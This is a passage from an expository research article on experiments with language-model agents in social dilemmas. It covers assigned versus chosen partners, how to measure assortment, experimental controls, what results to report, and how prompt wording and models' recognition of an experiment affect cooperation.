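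The five agents in GovSim depend on the same resource from start to finish, so any agent that takes too much hurts its own future income. If agents could empty one lake and move to another, they would have less reason to limit their catch. Freedom to leave could therefore make overfishing worse, unless the next community could see what had happened to the previous one.

### Why designers assign partners

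Assigning partners makes it easier to tell what caused a result. Tewolde explains that *CoopEval* keeps the models and games the same and changes only the mechanism. The Concordia contest's organisers likewise controlled the mix of agents so they could attribute a score to the agent under test. Vallinder and Hughes never paired the same agents twice, in order to study reputation without direct retaliation.

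Even random changes of partner complicate the analysis. In *CoopEval*, the order in which agents met added variation to their scores and ruled out two of the three performance measures. One of these was the measure based on selection, so the earlier table has no selection results for reputation. Partner choice would complicate the analysis further, because each model's choices would affect whom the others could meet.

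Fixed pairing is also cheaper than letting agents choose partners. Six models can form 36 ordered pairs, and researchers can run each pair separately as often as they like. Agents that choose from a common pool influence one another, so a whole population may provide little more than one independent observation. Thirty independent pairs need 60 agents, while 30 populations of 20 need 600. A single run of the donor game, with 12 agents and ten generations, cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

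Assigning partners can also reveal behaviour that choice would hide. If an agent avoided every extortionate opponent, researchers could not see how it responds to extortion. That response still matters if the agent might later be unable to avoid such an opponent.

Finally, some real systems do assign partners. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, describe a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. An orchestrator, the program that coordinates such a team, can decide which agent works with which, so a test with free partner choice would be a poor model of it. The prisoner's dilemma may be a poor model too. Lee and colleagues point out that these agents exist only to serve a common goal, and if none has interests of its own, none gains by exploiting the others. Fixed-pair dilemmas better fit a platform that assigns work between agents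 with different owners, such as a shipper's agent and a carrier's, and lets neither refuse the other.

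## How to tell changed behaviour from changed matching

If more pairs cooperate once agents can choose their partners, the agents may have become more cooperative. Or they may be behaving exactly as before, but meeting different partners or playing more rounds with some than with others. An improvement that comes only from matching disappears as soon as agents can no longer choose their partners.

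### Better partners without better behaviour

Suppose half the agents in a population always cooperate and half always defect, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under random pairing, each agent meets a cooperator half the time. Under perfect sorting, each agent meets only agents of its own type.

| | Random pairing | Perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators earn** | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Defectors earn** | 3 | 1 |
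| **Average earnings** | 2.25 | 2 |
| **Pairs in which both cooperate** | 25% | 50% |
| **Moves that are cooperative** | 50% | 50% |

Mutual cooperation doubles and average earnings fall, although no agent has changed what it does. Earnings fall because two mixed pairs earn 10 in total, while the pair of cooperators and the pair of defectors that replace them earn 6 + 2 = 8. In general, sorting lowers average earnings if T + S is greater than R + P, and raises them if it is smaller. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) includes the same comparison in its formula for a group's average payoff, as the term R − S − T + P.

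In the donation game, a cooperator and a defector who meet earn −c and b, which add up to b − c. The payoffs for mutual cooperation (b − c) and mutual defection (0) have the same sum. If half the agents cooperate, sorting them so that each meets only its own type raises cooperators' earnings from b/2 − c to b − c and lowers defectors' from b/2 to 0, so the average stays at (b − c)/2. For a fixed number of ties, sorting would lower average earnings under Wang and colleagues' original payoffs (7 − 1 is more than 4 + 1) but raise them under the modified payoffs in the same study (7 − 5 is less than 4 − 1).

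The share of cooperative moves can also mislead when agents play unequal numbers of rounds. If ten cooperators keep their partners and play 100 rounds each, while ten defectors spend half their time searching and play only 50 each, two-thirds of all moves are cooperative even though half the agents are defectors.

### Measuring assortment

The usual measure is an index of assortativity, which Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, used to study how matching like with like can maintain cooperation. Yang and Yue (2019), in *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies*, write it as

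a = P(C|C) − P(C|D),

the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator minus the chance that a defector's partner is one. In the example above, a is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under random pairing and 1 − 0 = 1 under perfect sorting. The leavers in the model of Graser and colleagues, who spent 74% of their rounds together when half the population defected, come out at 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

If a share p of the agents cooperates and all agents play equally often, the share of pairs in which both cooperate is

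p² + a·p(1 − p).

The first term is the rate of mutual cooperation expected under random pairing, and the second is the amount that sorting adds. Half of all pairs could therefore be mutually cooperative because 50% of agents cooperate and pair only with each other, or because 71% cooperate and pair at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoff is 2 in the first population and about 2.6 in the second.

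The index equals 1 − m/(2p(1 − p)), where m is the share of pairs that are mixed and p is the share of agents that cooperate. In a small population, random pairing gives an average index slightly below zero, because no agent can meet itself. With four cooperators and four defectors, a cooperator has a 3/7 chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector has a 4/7 chance, so the expected index is 3/7 − 4/7, or about −0.14.

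Deciding who counts as a cooperator is harder. Suppose the experimenter classifies agents by their current moves. If agents in fixed, randomly assigned pairs copy each other until both cooperate or both defect, the index reaches 1 even though nobody has chosen a partner. Classifying agents by what they did before the experiment began is safer. Yang and Yue's students first played five rounds with random partners and no feedback, which measured how cooperative each student was at the start.

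Yang and Yue's experiment also shows that strong sorting does not always make people cooperate more. They divided 210 students into groups of 14, with payoffs of 12, 8, 3 and 1. In some groups, a computer paired students at random. In others, it ranked them by how much they had cooperated in the last five rounds and paired neighbours in the ranking. The students knew the rule but could not choose their partners. Ranking produced fewer mixed pairs than would occur by chance, and students who cooperated more earned more, whereas under random pairing they earned less. But the typical cooperation rate did not rise significantly. It ranged from 14% to 26% in the five randomly paired groups and from 8% to 41% in the five ranked groups. Two of the ranked groups cooperated less than any random group. In ranked groups with two added computer players that always cooperated, the range was 38% to 62%.

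Sorting can raise mutual cooperation more when agents differ more in how often they cooperate. If each agent cooperates at its own fixed rate and doesn't react to its partner, perfect sorting raises the share of mutually cooperative pairs by the variance of those rates. In the example of unconditional cooperators and defectors, the variance is 0.25, which accounts for the whole rise from 25% to 50%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured standard deviations on the fixed grid of 17 percentage points for people and 7 for Llama 4 agents. With that much variation, perfect sorting would add about 3 percentage points of mutual cooperation among the people and half a point among the agents, so any larger rise would have to come from changed behaviour.

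### An experiment that separates the effects

*Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes assortment caused by a population's structure, such as neighbours imitating each other, from assortment caused by choosing among candidates. The assortment index is the same in both cases, so finding the cause requires an experiment.

Such an experiment could turn refusal, leaving and partner selection on and off independently, which gives eight versions of the game. It could run each version with and without a public record of past moves. The switching cost matters only in the four versions where agents can leave, so only those need both a low and a high cost, which makes 24 conditions in total. The outside payoff, the models and the number of agents should stay the same throughout.

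Leaving needs one more control, because it also makes partnerships shorter. In this control, agents cannot leave, but the program breaks up as many pairs each round as broke up when they could, and picks those pairs at random. Some of the most useful comparisons are then:

| Compare | With | To measure the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| **Random break-ups at the matched rate** | Fixed pairs | Shorter partnerships |
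| **Agents that can leave** | Random break-ups at the matched rate | Agents deciding which pairs end |
| **Assigned partners with a public record** | Assigned partners without one | Information about the partner |
| **Chosen partners with a public record** | Assigned partners with one | Choosing among candidates |

Zhang and colleagues' experiment in Beijing shows why the random break-ups matter. Students who could leave cooperated less than those who could not (56% against 72%), but part of that gap may come from shorter partnerships. The computer ended 17% of pairs after each round. When students could also leave, even pairs of cooperators separated after about 25% of rounds, and other pairs far more often. Suppose pairs broken up at random at the higher rate had cooperated 50% of the time. Shorter partnerships would then have lowered cooperation by 22 percentage points (from 72% to 50%),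 and letting students decide which pairs to end would have raised it by 6 (from 50% to 56%).

That remaining effect still combines sorting with the threat of being left. Comparing behaviour before anyone can leave helps separate the two. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, each participant played two trust games with the same partner. Some knew they would keep this partner for the rest of the study, and others knew either person could leave after the second game. Any difference between the groups in those two games must come from what people expected, because nobody had yet changed partner.

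The experimenter can save a copy of every AI agent at the end of a run, including its memory, then pair the copies at random without the option to leave. This test is impossible with people. If the copies keep cooperating with their new partners, their behaviour has changed. If cooperation drops at once, it depended on who was matched with whom or on the threat of a partner leaving.

An agent may cooperate more without having changed its rule. A tit-for-tat agent, for example, cooperates more when it meets more cooperators. Researchers can test whether the rule has changed by pairing the agent with scripted partners, which play the same moves in every condition. Huynh and colleagues placed each model in their collective-risk game with five such partners and found the most profitable response by checking every sequence of ten moves the model could make. When the partners' contributions made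 it pointless to contribute, every model still contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was certain. Groups made up of copies of one model could not have revealed this, because a model that adapts and a model with a fixed habit may play identically in such groups.

### What to report

A single cooperation rate cannot capture all of these changes. An experiment in which agents choose partners should report at least:

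- Cooperation per round and per agent. The two differ when agents play unequal numbers of rounds, as can happen in tournaments like Tonini and Galke's, where players can end matches early.
- Cooperation in the first round with each new partner. Later rounds include only pairs that survived. If everyone leaves defectors, unconditional cooperators and defectors who meet at random cooperate 50% of the time in first rounds and 100% in second rounds, without anyone behaving better.
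- Earnings of the worst-off, and how those agents behaved at the start. In the sorting example, the lowest average falls from 1.5 to 1, but the agents who receive it are defectors instead of cooperators.
- The number of agents left without a partner, and whether they refused others or others refused them.
- Time spent searching. A cooperator that earns 3 a game but spends a third of its rounds searching for no pay averages 2.

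Inequality and harm need separate measures. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), a study of agents in a changing network, measures inequality with a version of the Gini coefficient that allows for negative earnings. It measures harm as the share of agents whose total earnings are below zero.

Suppose half of a large population cooperates in the donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 1. Under random pairing, cooperators average −0.25 a round and defectors 0.75. Under perfect sorting, they average 0.5 and 0. In both cases, average earnings are 0.25 and the inequality index is 0.5, but sorting reduces the share of agents that lose money from half to none.

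The results should also report the mix of agents. *CoopEval* notes that an agent's performance in games like these can be measured only relative to a population.

### Recognising the game

Language models' training data include many accounts of classic experiments, so a model may recognise the one it is in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six requirements for simulations with language models, including that agents should not know what the experiment is testing and that prompts should not push them towards a result. Its September 2026 version audits 576 studies. When six recent models read the studies' instructions, they identified the aim 65% of the time, and about 84% of the time for strategic games and social dilemmas. The models also judged that about half of the prompts steered agents unnecessarily, though these judgements agreed only moderately with human reviewers' judgements.

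A model that can name an experiment when asked won't necessarily behave differently in it. The paper therefore reran five published simulations with revised designs. One had tested a theory about which patterns of friendship and enmity are stable in groups of three. When agents had to infer who was friends with whom from conversation instead of receiving a list, the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. In another simulation, of how networks grow, agents had chosen friends from a list showing how many friends each candidate already had. The revised version hid these numbers and let agents talk to the candidates, but a few agents still became very popular.

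The audit covers simulations that stand in for human society. Recognition matters for a different reason when the question is how AI agents themselves will behave. An agent in a real marketplace will rarely see a table of four payoffs, so it may not behave there as it does in the textbook game. Neutral labels are only a partial remedy. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* called the moves Blue and Yellow, but its prompt still listed all four payoffs. The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, the kind of steering the audit criticises.

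### Wording, history and motive

Small changes in wording can have larger effects than many of the mechanisms under study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All the agents received the same description, which said they were strategic players who wanted to maximise their payoff, but its format varied. The cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents was 76 percentage points lower when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing the format of the game's history usually made little difference.

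Experimenters can't offer agents a new option without adding words to the prompt, and those words may change behaviour by themselves. One safeguard is to give the comparison group an extra option with an equally long description but no effect on the game, such as changing the colour of the agent's name. Another is to run every condition with several wordings and check that partner choice shifts cooperation in the same direction in each. The prompt should also explain how leaving works without suggesting when to do it. For example, telling an agent "you may leave a partner who cheats you" comes close to instructing it to play Out-for-Tat.

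Changing partners can also change what is in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds, reports that longer recall erodes cooperation. If a new partner means a blank history, agents that leave may cooperate more only because their prompts are shorter. Random break-ups at the same rate control for this, as long as they clear the history in the same way. *Modeling Human Behavior* compared fixed and shuffled partners, but the shuffled partners had no memory, so its results don't isolate the effect of changing partners.

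Information about candidates can affect behaviour even when agents cannot choose their partners. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that telling a model how similar its partner is to itself can induce cooperation. A list that names the model behind each candidate might have the same effect, so the experiment needs a condition in which agents get the same information but are assigned their partners.

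Researchers also can't assume that earning points motivates a model. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that it is unclear what motivates models, and that current models' behaviour can change dramatically with the framing of a task and the role it suggests. They propose experiments in which different motives predict different behaviour. For example, a researcher can vary whether others will learn of an agent's move while keeping everything else about those others the same. If the agent cooperates just as often when nobody will find out, it probably isn't cooperating to keep a partner or attract a better one.
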